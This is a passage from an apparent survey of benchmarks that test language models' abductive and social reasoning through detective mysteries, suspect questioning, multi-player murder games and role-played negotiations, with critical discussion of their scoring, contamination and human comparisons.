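The rule is a convention of this benchmark. Real murderers may have no motive anyone can find, and a reader who doesn't know the convention could reasonably choose a suspect with two strong facts against them over one with three weaker ones. A MuSR score therefore depends partly on knowing how the stories were made.

Most of GPT-4's errors seem to have come from judging the individual facts rather than counting them. Sprague and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge means, motive and opportunity in separate prompts, then used a program to pick the suspect with the most. This scored 77.6%, slightly less than when GPT-4 applied the same rule by itself. When Sprague and colleagues read a few of the models' answers, they found cases where a model committed to a suspect too early or chose the one with the strongest motive despite the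 rule.

The GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scores come from *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models. On MuSR, people had the rule and could reason as long as they liked, while these two models didn't have the rule and had to reply with only a number. The gap between models and people, which the survey describes as especially large, is therefore not a fair comparison. The closest comparison for GPT-5.4's 60.8% is GPT-4's 64.8% on the plain question.

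That would mean no progress on MuSR in about three years, and it is hard to believe that models' reasoning hasn't improved in that time. More likely, the plain question doesn't include enough information for models to identify the intended answer. The seven-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 250 cases could also be chance.

GPT-5.4 scores much higher on True Detective than GPT-4 did when answering immediately, and its score is statistically indistinguishable from the average visitor's. Neither score shows the best that current models can do, since stronger models have come out and normally reason before answering. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game into a test with clues given in stages and open-ended answers. During 2025, models rose on this test from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%.

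### Finding clues and connecting them

When a model gets a mystery wrong, we can't tell from its answer alone whether it missed a clue or found it but misunderstood it. *Piecing Together Clues* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DetectBench, a benchmark built from online detective puzzles that scores the two separately. It has 3,928 multiple-choice questions on much shorter texts, averaging about 190 tokens (roughly 140 words). Each question comes with a "clue graph", which lists the relevant passages and shows how to combine them step by step. GPT-4 drafted most of this material, and people checked it.

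The model has to answer the question and pick out the clues. The clue score measures how closely the passages the model quotes match the annotated ones, using the longest sequence of words they share.

Gu and colleagues had 50 students at Chinese universities answer 15 questions each. The students averaged 74.1%, with individual scores from 53.3% to 93.3%. GPT-4 scored between 53% and 62%, depending on the prompt. Its clue scores were at most 46 out of 100 unless the prompt contained the clues or the answer. The later paper *DetectBench* (2024) reports a clue score of about 65 for people.

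Giving GPT-4 the annotated clues raised its accuracy only from 56.5% to 64.8%. This suggests that connecting the clues was a large part of the difficulty, which fits the True Detective result, where the hint that helped so much also contained the connections. The evidence is shaky, however, because GPT-4's accuracy with the clues fell to 40.1% when the prompt also included three solved examples. That drop probably has more to do with the prompt than with GPT-4's ability to solve mysteries.

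In the published DetectBench example, somebody murders a woman on a snowy night in a room with a red-hot gas stove. A young man says he watched from 20 metres away and saw a blond man with a beard and black-rimmed glasses. To judge whether he is lying, the reader needs to know about condensation, because the window of such a hot room would have fogged up. "How" questions make up 41.9% of DetectBench and "who" questions only 11.7%.

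*TurnaboutLLM* (2025) tests whether models can detect false testimony in cases from the detective video games Ace Attorney and Danganronpa. The model has to find a witness statement and a piece of evidence that contradict each other. This is close to catching a liar, but it doesn't test social understanding, because the model can show that a statement is false without working out whether the witness was mistaken, frightened or protecting someone.

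### Right answers for bad reasons

A lucky guess earns full marks on a multiple-choice mystery, which is a serious problem when there are only two suspects. If a model solves a share v of the cases and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is v + (1 − v)/2. GPT-4's 80.4% on MuSR would then correspond to solving about 61% of the cases, and GPT-5.4's 60.8% to solving about 22%.

For example, *AbductionBench* (2026) describes a MuSR case in which Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right murderer after a muddled, self-contradictory argument. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model wrote that a suspect called Milton owned the murder weapon, then wrote that no direct evidence linked him to it. It chose the other suspect and was wrong, but the same careless reasoning would have earned a point if Milton had been innocent.

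Having the model try several lines of reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) describes an example from a murder mystery involving a crossbow. Nearly all the attempts ended with the same argument for Isabelle's guilt, that she belonged to an archery club and was in the kitchen at the time. The murderer was Nicole, who owned a medieval crossbow, had been at the scene all day and had a history of acquaintances dying suspiciously. Because the wording varied between attempts, one repeated argument looked like several independent ones that agreed.

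The obvious remedy is to score the evidence as well as the answer. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) criticises existing mystery tests because few require models to select the sentences that support their conclusion. DetectBench already does something close to this. DetectiveQA includes reference reasoning steps for its 1,200 questions, which are about detective novels averaging over 100,000 tokens. Scoring evidence is difficult, however, because several good lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer. In the later DetectBench paper, people answered 74.1% of questions correctly but scored only 63.8% on identifying the evidence. Some may have used clues that the annotators hadn't marked.

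### Novels the model may already know

Contamination is a worry with published mysteries, because the training data may include the novel itself, as well as study guides and reviews that give away the ending.

*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) is a benchmark built from out-of-copyright detective fiction, including many Sherlock Holmes stories and several Agatha Christie novels. GPT-4-turbo identified 83.5% of the culprits, GPT-4o 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 74.1%. Gupta acknowledged that models had probably seen the texts, and checked for memorisation by also making versions with different character names. One version swapped all the names, and others used the names of Harry Potter characters, Hollywood stars or Bollywood stars.

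If models were simply remembering that Dr Sheppard killed Roger Ackroyd, new names should have caused a large drop in accuracy. Gupta reports that models did best with the original names and noticeably worse with the full swap. Accuracy was higher with the famous names than with the full swap, although the paper's abstract describes widely recognised names as the most harmful.

Even a small drop after the characters are renamed would be evidence only against the simplest kind of memorisation, in which the model repeats a famous name. It wouldn't show that the model worked out the solution. A story about a vanished racehorse and a dead trainer on Dartmoor can be recognised as "Silver Blaze" whatever the characters are called. A model can recall that the trainer was the wrongdoer, then find his new name in the text.

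The models may also have been able to read the answer near the end of each story. Gupta doesn't describe removing the passage where the detective reveals the culprit, and prints two of these passages as examples. If the models received complete stories, they would need neither memory nor deduction, and a score of 83% is rather low.

A large drop would also be hard to interpret, because swapping every name can obscure which characters are related and make forms of address inconsistent. Those changes alone might confuse a reader who had never seen the story.

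Researchers would learn more if they rewrote the clues to make a different character guilty and cut the ending. A model that relied on memory would still name the original culprit instead of the one the new clues point to. New stories would also work, if nobody had published them before the models were trained.

True Detective has a similar weakness. Its puzzles come from a public website that has been running for well over a decade, so models may have been trained on them. This could explain some of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4.

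Sprague and colleagues designed MuSR partly to avoid the problem, since their program can always produce new mysteries. But this helps only researchers who produce them, and Salimi and colleagues used the original 250, which had been public for years. New stories from the same program would still have two suspects, a chapter for each, and a murderer with all three gold facts. A model could learn this pattern without having seen any particular story.

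### Endings with more than one good answer

A mystery also needs a solution that careful readers can accept. Del and Fishel admit that some of their puzzles may be badly defined, since even the ten best solvers missed 10 to 20% of them. On such puzzles, an answer marked wrong may be as reasonable as the official one.

In the foggy-window case from DetectBench, the correct option is that the young man couldn't have seen the murderer's features through the window, but the clue graph also suggests that he was inside the room and may be guilty. Another option, that he lied about the time, looks plausible too, because he claimed to have watched the murder at 11 pm and the victim died at about 8 pm. For "Silver Blaze", *WHODUNIT* lists the trainer, John Straker, as the culprit, although he is the dead man and the horse killed him.

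MuSR's plan should prevent this sort of ambiguity, but the story can depart from the plan. In one published example, the victim dies in a casino, and the innocent suspect, a chef called Rosemary, is supposed to have had no opportunity to commit the murder. But after questioning her in a restaurant kitchen, the detective walks out "onto the casino floor". So Rosemary apparently works at the scene of the crime, which gives her the opportunity she was meant to lack. The case against the murderer, Harry, is still stronger.

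Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, offer a way to distinguish a hard mystery from an unfair one. They borrow the idea of fair play from detective fiction, where the reader should have a real chance of solving the case but shouldn't find it easy. They measure how poorly informed a reader is by comparing the reader's beliefs, p, with those of an ideal reader who knows everything about how such stories are written, p*:

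H = −Σ p*(y) × ln p(y)

The sum runs over the suspects, y. Suppose the ideal reader is 90% sure that Nora killed Leon. A reader who has no idea gives each suspect 50% and gets H = 0.69. One who is misled by Felix's deleted messages and gives Nora only 20% gets 1.47, which is worse than having no idea. A careful reader who gives her 85% gets 0.34. In a good mystery, the careless reader scores above 0.69 and the careful one well below it. If a reader who makes the best use of the clues still scores near 0.69, the story is ambiguous and doesn't belong in a benchmark with a single correct answer.

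Wagner and colleagues used language models as simulated readers and found that even strong models had trouble writing mysteries that were both surprising and fair. Human readers also rated published stories as fairer than generated ones. These findings are a reason to be wary of synthetic mysteries. However, MuSR fixes the solution before the story is written, and people's scores on it suggest that most of the cases are solvable.

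Wagner and colleagues also point out that readers use information a detective wouldn't have, such as an author's favourite twists or the number of pages left. A model trained on thousands of detective stories could do the same. Sprague and colleagues tested one such shortcut, always accusing the suspect with the longest chapter, and found that it was right exactly half the time, though there may be subtler shortcuts they didn't test.

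### What naming a culprit measures

Researchers disagree about which ability these tests measure. Del and Fishel call it abductive reasoning, while Gupta calls it deductive. Salimi and colleagues classify even *WHODUNIT* as abductive, because the reader has to infer a hidden explanation from the clues. They divide abduction into generating possible explanations and choosing the best one. When the model is given a list of suspects, much of the first step is already done.

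Answer options can make a task far easier. On a medical benchmark, GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis among its top three 98.7% of the time when it had a list of candidates, but only 63.0% when it had to come up with them itself. Mysteries with answer options may overstate models' ability in the same way.

These tests can be called social because crimes in fiction grow out of jealousy, humiliation and fear, and because suspects lie. Explaining why Nora killed Leon requires understanding why she was hurt. People also learn about one another from scattered remarks and small inconsistencies in behaviour, and a mystery comes closer to this than a Social IQa question does.

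Still, most of these tests score only whether a model names the murderer, not whether it can explain the murder. The egg hunt depends on positions, the foggy window depends on physics, and in MuSR a solver that ignored motives could in principle reach 83%. A high score is better evidence of abductive reasoning over a long text than of social intelligence. A low score is even harder to interpret, because the cause may be a failure to track details, unfamiliarity with the benchmark's conventions or a doubtful answer key.

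MuSR also contains a more direct test of theory of mind. In its stories about misplaced objects, as in those that Sap and colleagues gave GPT-3, the model has to say where a character would look. When given an explanation of the reasoning strategy, GPT-4 scored 60.9% on these stories, against 95.0% for the human majority. On the murder mysteries, it scored 80.4%, against 94.1%. GPT-4 was much further behind people when the answer depended on what a character knew, partly because the object questions have more answer options, so guessing gets only about a quarter of them right.

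Researchers could use matched stories to test whether murder mysteries measure social reasoning. One version would have two suspects with means, motives and opportunities. The other would have the same length and structure but concern two machine parts, either of which might have caused a breakdown. If models ranked in the same order and made similar errors on both, there would be little reason to call the murder version social. Researchers could also score only the MuSR cases in which the innocent suspect lacks a motive, since the reasoning trees already identify those cases.

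Even that would test only how well a model understands people, not how well it interacts with them. In MuSR, the model only reads what Detective Winston found out, after he has already decided whom to visit, what to ask and when to stop pressing a nervous suspect.

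## Detective cases in which evidence must be gathered

A model that has to gather evidence can fail in ways that a model given all the evidence can't. In the orchestra case, a model that never asks where Felix spent the interval can't rule him out, however well it reasons. It also has to decide when it has enough evidence to accuse someone. If its clues come from other people, what it learns depends partly on how it asks and on what those people want it to believe.

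Most tests include only some of these choices. Tests that let the model choose where to look often have nobody to talk to, and those that let it question suspects usually fix the number of questions.

### Watson & Holmes

In the board game Watson & Holmes, three to seven players race to solve a case. They read an introduction, then bid carriage tokens to visit a location, where they privately read a card of clues. A player who feels ready goes to 221B Baker Street, sees the questions and writes down answers. A player who gets any answer wrong loses, and the others carry on.

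Leelawat and Griffin used the same texts without the contest. In their benchmark, a single solver sees the questions from the start and visits the locations in any order until none is left. The solver answers every question after the introduction and again after each location. In the tutorial case, one question is exactly how John Bont died. Foam around his mouth, a puncture wound in his chest and the recent purchase of a medical kit suggest that somebody injected him with strychnine.

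Eleven cases count towards the score. They average 2,900 words and about 15 locations, and have 37 open questions in total. The publisher doesn't distribute the game's texts online, so the models had probably not seen them.

Each answer gets 0 to 3 points, from nothing correct to everything correct. The final score uses only the last answers, the progressive score averages all the stages, and the overall score is the mean of the two. In a case with 15 locations, the solver answers each question 16 times. A solver who scores 0 until the fifth location and 3 from then on gets a progressive score of 2.06, a final score of 3 and an overall score of 2.53. A solver who scores 3 only at the last location gets 0.19, 3 and 1.59.

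GPT-4.1 marks the answers. To check its marking, five people independently marked a set of sample answers. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same mark as a person 87.4% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. However, the researchers wrote the sample answers themselves and used them to choose the best of five grading prompts, so agreement on real answers may be a little lower. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, so it marked its own answers.

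### Comparing models with five students

| Solver | Progressive | Final | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |

According to Leelawat and Griffin, about half of the models' rise into the top 5% of the human group came from steady improvement over nine months of 2025. The other half came from a jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

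"Top 5%" is a strong claim to base on a comparison with five people. It assumes that human scores follow a bell curve and extends the curve past the best student, which puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating both the average and the spread from five people lowers this to roughly the 92nd. Leelawat and Griffin's own 95% interval, which also covers the choice of questions and the variation between runs, goes from the 86th percentile to the 100th. For GPT-4.1, it goes from 0 to the 91st, which is too wide to show much about the model's rank.

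The five students were all computer science undergraduates at University College London, and some may not have tried their hardest. Those who took longer did much better. The best score on each case earned double pay, which Leelawat and Griffin suspect discouraged players who saw little chance of winning. The safer conclusion is only that GPT-5 outscored these particular students.

Most of GPT-5's lead over the best student comes from the progressive score. GPT-5 solved the cases only slightly more completely, but much earlier. It visited the locations in much the same order as the students (an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.44 between students), so a better route doesn't seem to be the reason. It was already ahead of the average student after the introduction, before it had visited any locations.

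At that stage, when there was little evidence, GPT-5's advantage was greatest on questions that required inductive reasoning, or generalising from earlier observations. Leelawat and Griffin describe its answers as bold leaps based on several slight clues that people easily miss. But GPT-5 itself rated how much induction each question required. The prompt also told models to guess if unsure, while the students may not have fully understood how much their early answers counted.

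Models did worse compared with the students on longer cases, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words, far less than these models can take in at once. This could be an early sign that models would struggle with longer investigations. The evidence is weak, though, because the 37 questions come from only eleven cases, and something else about the long cases could explain the result.

Leelawat and Griffin expected the leading models to reach the benchmark's ceiling by the end of 2026, so it is probably of little use for ranking current ones. In the board game, a player has to guess which location a rival wants and how close that rival is to an answer. The adaptation removed most of this social part by dropping the bidding and the rivals, so the solver just reads a mystery story in pieces, in any order. Across the models that Leelawat and Griffin could compare, scores correlated most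 strongly (0.73) with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

### Questioning suspects

In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) present AR-Bench, which tests whether models can ask for information they lack. In its detective cases, the model puts 25 questions to five suspects, one at a time, and then names the murderer. Another model, Llama-3.1-405B, plays the suspects. It has a private account of each suspect's day and answers each question in a single sentence.

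As in MuSR, only the murderer has means, motive and opportunity. The fifth suspect is a decoy with no connection to the crime. The decoy's instructions are to learn about the case from the detective's questions, "sow confusion" and try to look guilty.

In one case, Evelyn Carter kills the historian Jonathan Reed, her academic rival, with a brass candlestick during an argument in a library at 4:30 pm. Clara Whitmore, the librarian, hears raised voices and sees Carter leave at 4:45, looking upset. Samantha Greene, a research assistant, is the decoy.

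GPT-4o got this case wrong. It asked Whitmore whether she had noticed anything unusual that evening, and she said everything had seemed normal when she left at 5:30. It put a similar question to Greene, who claimed to have overheard a muffled conversation about a manuscript. Whitmore would probably have named Carter if GPT-4o had asked her who left the library that afternoon. Zhou and colleagues found that models often asked vague questions like these, while successful transcripts contained more specific ones, such as whether a suspect had touched the candlestick.

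AR-Bench also has two tasks without suspects. In a situation puzzle, the model asks yes-or-no questions to explain something strange, such as how a family could receive a letter from a man buried months ago (he had faked his death). In number guessing, the model tries to find a four-digit number and learns after each guess how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number.

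| Solver | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Number guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 43 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 49 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| Undergraduates | 80 | 67 | 100 |

These models are all old now, and the human figures come from a small trial. The detective and number scores are each based on 100 test cases, so their margin of error is up to ten points. Llama-3.1-8B's detective score ranged from 31% to 45% depending on a setting that controls the randomness of the output. GPT-4o-mini's lead over the larger GPT-4o is therefore only weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

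The situation-puzzle scores are harder to interpret because they measure how much the text characters in the model's explanation overlap with those in the official one. Any two English paragraphs of similar length share many letters, so a wrong explanation can score quite well, and a correct one worded differently can lose points.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the questioning itself. Each detective case has a list of key questions whose answers together reveal the solution, and a model judges how many can be answered from the transcript so far. GPT-4o's transcripts contained answers to 23% of the key questions after five rounds, 41% after ten and 51% after 25. Progress slowed because models kept asking for information that they already had or that didn't help.

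Questioning and accusations didn't always improve together. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from other cases, chosen because they had raised the questioning score. The model's accuracy doubled from 31% to 62%, but its questioning score fell from 43% to 35%. They credit the training with developing active reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the lower questioning score. The model may instead have learned some regularity in how GPT-4o had written the cases. With 100 rounds instead of 25, Llama-3.1-70B uncovered more but was no better at naming the murderer, which it did in only 37% of cases.

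Errors differed between models and tasks. GPT-4o misread the murderer's timeline in 31% of the detective cases it failed and overlooked decisive evidence in 15%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 10% and 61%. In situation puzzles, both models usually invented details that the answers did not support, and in number guessing they usually misunderstood the feedback.

### What makes a question worth asking

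Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, tried to improve the questions with a program that keeps track of what the model doesn't know. It assigns a probability to each possible state of affairs, θ, and picks the question whose answer, y, should reduce the uncertainty most:

gain = H(θ) − Σ P(y) × H(θ | y)

H is the entropy, which is zero when the solver is certain. With five equally likely suspects, it is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Suppose a witness would say yes to a question if either of two suspects were guilty, and no if any of the other three were. A yes leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and a no leaves 1.58. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.58, or 1.35 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by 0.97 bits on average. Asking a suspect "Did you kill him?" provides no information if the guilty and the innocent would both say no.

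On AR-Bench's detective cases, this method was 14.6% more accurate than the competing ones, which supports Zhou and colleagues' view that weak questions were part of the problem. But to value a question correctly, the program has to predict what a guilty person would say, and it relies on a language model to rate each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely. The calculation therefore helps against a liar only if the language model predicts the lie.

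### Deciding when to stop

In a murder mystery from *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), the model chooses when to state its conclusion, and doing so ends the game. Watson & Holmes and AR-Bench neither make the solver decide when to commit nor penalise a wrong guess. The mystery's prompt tells the model to gather enough information first and warns that the culprit may be a witness or background character. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses a similar prompt but also tells the model to catch the culprit as quickly as possible, so the model has to balance speed against the risk of a mistake.

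In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) simulated the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the phone, bank, vehicle and government records those lives would produce. The model gets a question and some initial evidence, but no list of suspects, and chooses which records to search. It loses points for naming the wrong person and can decline to name anyone. If a wrong name lost as many points as a right one gained, naming someone would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 50% sure.

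Most of the 16 models that Semenov and Dorofeev tested couldn't do this work and named people whom the records didn't implicate. A few frontier models solved most of the tasks and held back from naming anyone when the evidence was too weak. The study dates from November 2026, so it is much better evidence about current models than AR-Bench's scores. It shows that the best models can direct a long investigation, although common deceptions still sometimes misled them. However, the models investigate people only through their records and never have to win anyone's trust or press a witness who is withholding information.

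### Murder mysteries with several players

Jubensha, or "scripted murder", is a detective game that became very popular in China in the late 2010s. Each player reads a private script about one character, and one of the characters is the murderer. The players receive clues, talk for several rounds and then vote. The civilians win if the murderer gets the most votes.

In *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected 1,115 of these games and had language-model agents play four of them, with four or five characters each. They thought the win rate alone would reveal too little, so they scored three abilities separately.

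The agents answered 720 factual questions about the scripts, which tested their mastery of information. They got about 77% right on their own scripts. On other players' scripts, which they couldn't see, agents with no memory of the conversation scored 31%, and the best version scored 50%. The 19-point difference is roughly what the agents learned by talking. The best version searched its memory of the conversation, added missing details to its draft answers and checked them against its script.

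Wu and colleagues measured how well players identified the murderer by the share of all votes that went to the murderer and by how often the civilians won. The civilians can win even when most votes are wrong. For example, if two of five players vote for the murderer and the other three each choose a different person, the civilians win with only 40% of the votes correct.

To test reasoning, Wu and colleagues asked the agents 56 questions that required combining information from several scripts. In one game, Dr Ling is on her way to kill Boss Yang when she hears a thump in the ventilation duct. Her script gives the time as 23:00, and according to Secretary Wen's script, Wen was crawling through the duct at that time, so she probably made the noise. Wu and colleagues reported the agents' accuracy and their "informed accuracy", which counts an answer only if the reasons are also right. With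 the same information, GPT-4 scored two to nearly three times as high as GPT-3.5. *PLAYER* (2024), a later study of murder-mystery agents, also asked them how, why, where and when the murder happened.

In *MIRAGE*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) had agents play eight scripts and record how much they trusted and suspected one another. The trust score is trust as a percentage of trust and suspicion combined. When the researchers forced the culprits to confess in one experiment, four small models barely reacted, with trust scores moving by less than four points. Cai and colleagues interpret a rise of 1.8 points in one model as growing suspicion, but by their formula it means more trust.

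Cai and colleagues' scores for interaction also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-3.5 ranked last of three OpenAI models when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and first when GPT-4 did.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses WhodunitBench, a set of 50 scripts whose clues include images. Models receive separate scores for perception, reasoning, role-play and the final vote. Among three older proprietary models, a version of Claude scored highest for role-play (7.9 out of 10) and GPT-4V lowest (6.4). But GPT-4V identified the murderer more often than Claude did (24% of the time against 19%), so playing a character convincingly and working out which character is guilty seem to be different skills.

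### Which tests require a model of why people lie

Nobody lies in number guessing or situation puzzles. KierstonBench includes false accounts, but the model can expose them by checking the records, without knowing who would want to deceive it or why. In Watson & Holmes, understanding why a character might lie can help, but the text on the cards doesn't change in response to what the solver does.

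AR-Bench's detective cases come closer. A detective who treats every suspicious remark as a sign of guilt will fall for the decoy, Greene, but may avoid this by asking why she is making herself look suspicious. Still, the detective can solve the case without understanding her, because Whitmore's testimony points to Carter. Greene's motive is also unusual, since innocent people seldom want the police to suspect them unless they are protecting somebody.

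Only the multi-player murder mysteries give a character both a strong motive to lie and the chance to adapt the lie to what others have said. Innocent characters have secrets too. Dr Ling, for example, goes to Boss Yang's room and finds him already dead, so she has good reason to lie about her evening even if someone else killed him. To vote well, the other players may have to distinguish lies that hide the murder from lies that hide something else.

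However, a correct vote doesn't prove that the civilians reasoned well. When models play every part, the civilians can also win because the murderer gave the secret away. In Wu and colleagues' games, the best agents correctly answered 51% of the questions about the murderer's script and 50% of those about other civilians' scripts, so the murderer had hidden no more than anyone else.

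## Role-played conversations with private goals

People hide information in everyday conversations as well as in murder mysteries. Someone who would pay $90 for a chair doesn't tell the seller, and the seller doesn't mention that he wants it gone by Sunday. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around such conversations, and many later researchers have reused or adapted it.

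### One episode of SOTOPIA

In one scenario, both players know that one person is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and that another is interested. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. No price satisfies both, so at least one of them has to give something up or walk away.

Each player also gets a character with an age, an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. The other player sees more or less of this profile depending on the characters' relationship. Family, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and some public information, such as owning two cats, while strangers see nothing.

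On each turn, a player can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. Everything happens in text, so a smile is a written description of the character smiling. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns.

GPT-4 wrote the 40 characters and the scenarios. The researchers checked them and threw out a tenth of the scenarios, leaving 90. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

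Suppose the buyer offers $70, the seller talks about the chair's age, and they settle on $84. The judge, usually GPT-4, reads the transcript and scores both players on seven dimensions. No rule sets how many of the ten goal points a buyer should get for paying $84 instead of $80.

| Dimension | Range | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
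| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Average of the seven | −4.3 to 5.7 | 3.31 | 2.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 |

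### What the average rewards

The overall score is the average of the seven dimensions. The highest possible score is (10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 7, or 5.7, and the lowest is −4.3. GPT-4's 3.31 is therefore about three quarters of the way up the scale.

All seven ranges are ten points wide, so their different starting points don't affect the ranking, which depends on how much scores vary within each range. GPT-4's scores across the seven dimensions add up to 10.1 points more than MPT's, and 8.3 of those points come from goals, believability and knowledge. Secrets and social rules make up two sevenths of the average, but they contributed nothing to GPT-4's lead because every model scored close to zero on both. They can still determine the result of a single episode, since a serious leak could lower the score as much as failing completely at the goal.

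Equal weights also involve a judgment about what people should care about. A buyer who gets the chair for $80 by insulting the seller might gain four points on the goal and lose four on the relationship, leaving the average unchanged. In a sale, the price also counts twice, once as the goal and once as financial benefit. Later researchers often emphasize the goal score. *SAVOIR* (2026), for instance, uses it as the main measure and also reports the average.

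### What the first models did

The scores in the table are now out of date. GPT-4 scored highest on most dimensions, but it was also the judge, and the next section discusses how far its marks can be trusted. Llama 2 finished well behind GPT-3.5, even though it had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on various static tests of language understanding. It often lost track of its character or failed to move the conversation forward. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it less on conversations with users.

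A weak partner also lowered the other player's score. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama 2 kept ignoring the question, GPT-4 pointed this out and asked again, and both failed. So a goal score, like a rating in a game, depends partly on the other players.

To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers picked the 20 tasks that looked hardest for it and called them SOTOPIA-hard. People played these tasks with each other in 20 episodes and with GPT-4 in 40, without knowing who their partner was.

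| Player | Partner | Goal (0 to 10) | Social rules (−10 to 0) | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Person | 4.85 | 0 | 2.59 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | −0.60 | 2.68 |
| Person | Person | 6.15 | −0.10 | 2.72 |

People did significantly better on goals, but the difference almost disappears in the overall average. The tasks were also difficult for GPT-4 in particular, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better on the other 430.

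The transcripts suggest why GPT-4 fell short. With a target price of $454, it sometimes opened at that price, so any concession would take it over its target. People opened at around $400. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn to people's 16.8, partly because it kept restating the other player's point before answering. When the players had to choose some music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. The goal score favours holding out, though many people would prefer GPT-4's compromise.

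The term "SOTOPIA-hard" has since changed meaning. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) and *SAVOIR* both use a version with 14 scenarios and five pairs of characters per scenario, for a total of 70 tasks. The judge has also often changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Recent scores on the hard set therefore can't be compared with the original 4.85.

### From what players say to what they do

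A SOTOPIA player can agree to anything, because the episode ends before anyone has to act on the agreement. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, tried to fix this with STSS, a benchmark set in a simulated town. One resident gets a task, such as holding a Valentine's Day party, and 10 to 12 others go about their day without knowing about it. The program counts how many turn up at the right place and time. If the target is five guests and three come, the score is 0.6.

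There are 30 tasks of five types: public events, appointments, outings with companions, online events and requests for help. For a test that takes fewer resources, Wang and colleagues also took 325 conversations from the simulations and checked whether the player conveyed the necessary information.

GPT-4 was much better at conversation than at completing tasks. With an extra planning step, it succeeded in 81% of the conversations but averaged only 0.55 in the full simulation. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the second gives partial credit for whole tasks. Without the planning step, GPT-4 scored 62% and 0.40. In the party task, for example, it invited people to "the cafe tomorrow" without planning, whereas with planning it specified which cafe and what time.

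In another task, Wolfgang had to find friends to exercise with in the park. Several agreed to meet him at 6 a.m., but most of them didn't wake up until 7, so the task failed even though the conversations had gone well. A judge reading only the transcripts would have missed the failure. It isn't clear that Wolfgang was at fault, though. GPT-4 spoke for him, while the older GPT-3.5 controlled the friends, and a real friend who had agreed to 6 a.m. would probably have set an alarm. The scores for individual types of task are weak evidence, because each type had only five or ten examples and Wang and colleagues ran every simulation just once, as a full evaluation cost about $300.

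### Scores of current models

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier way to check outcomes. In its benchmark, HICO-Bench, two players discuss an everyday problem and then separately write down the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan satisfies both players' private conditions. A model judge then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that nobody claimed authority they didn't have. A conversation that passes both checks is called a "verified success".

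In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. She wants him to look over a slide if she can attend, but needs him to present if she can't. "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind in both cases but is right only if she can't attend. Every scenario has two such versions, which differ in one private fact and share no correct plan, so a player who behaves the same way in both must fail at least one.

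Kang and colleagues adapted the situations from SOTOPIA and also had a model judge give SOTOPIA's usual ratings. They tested 13 models on 240 tasks each, including these:

| Model | Goal rating (0 to 10) | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51.3% |
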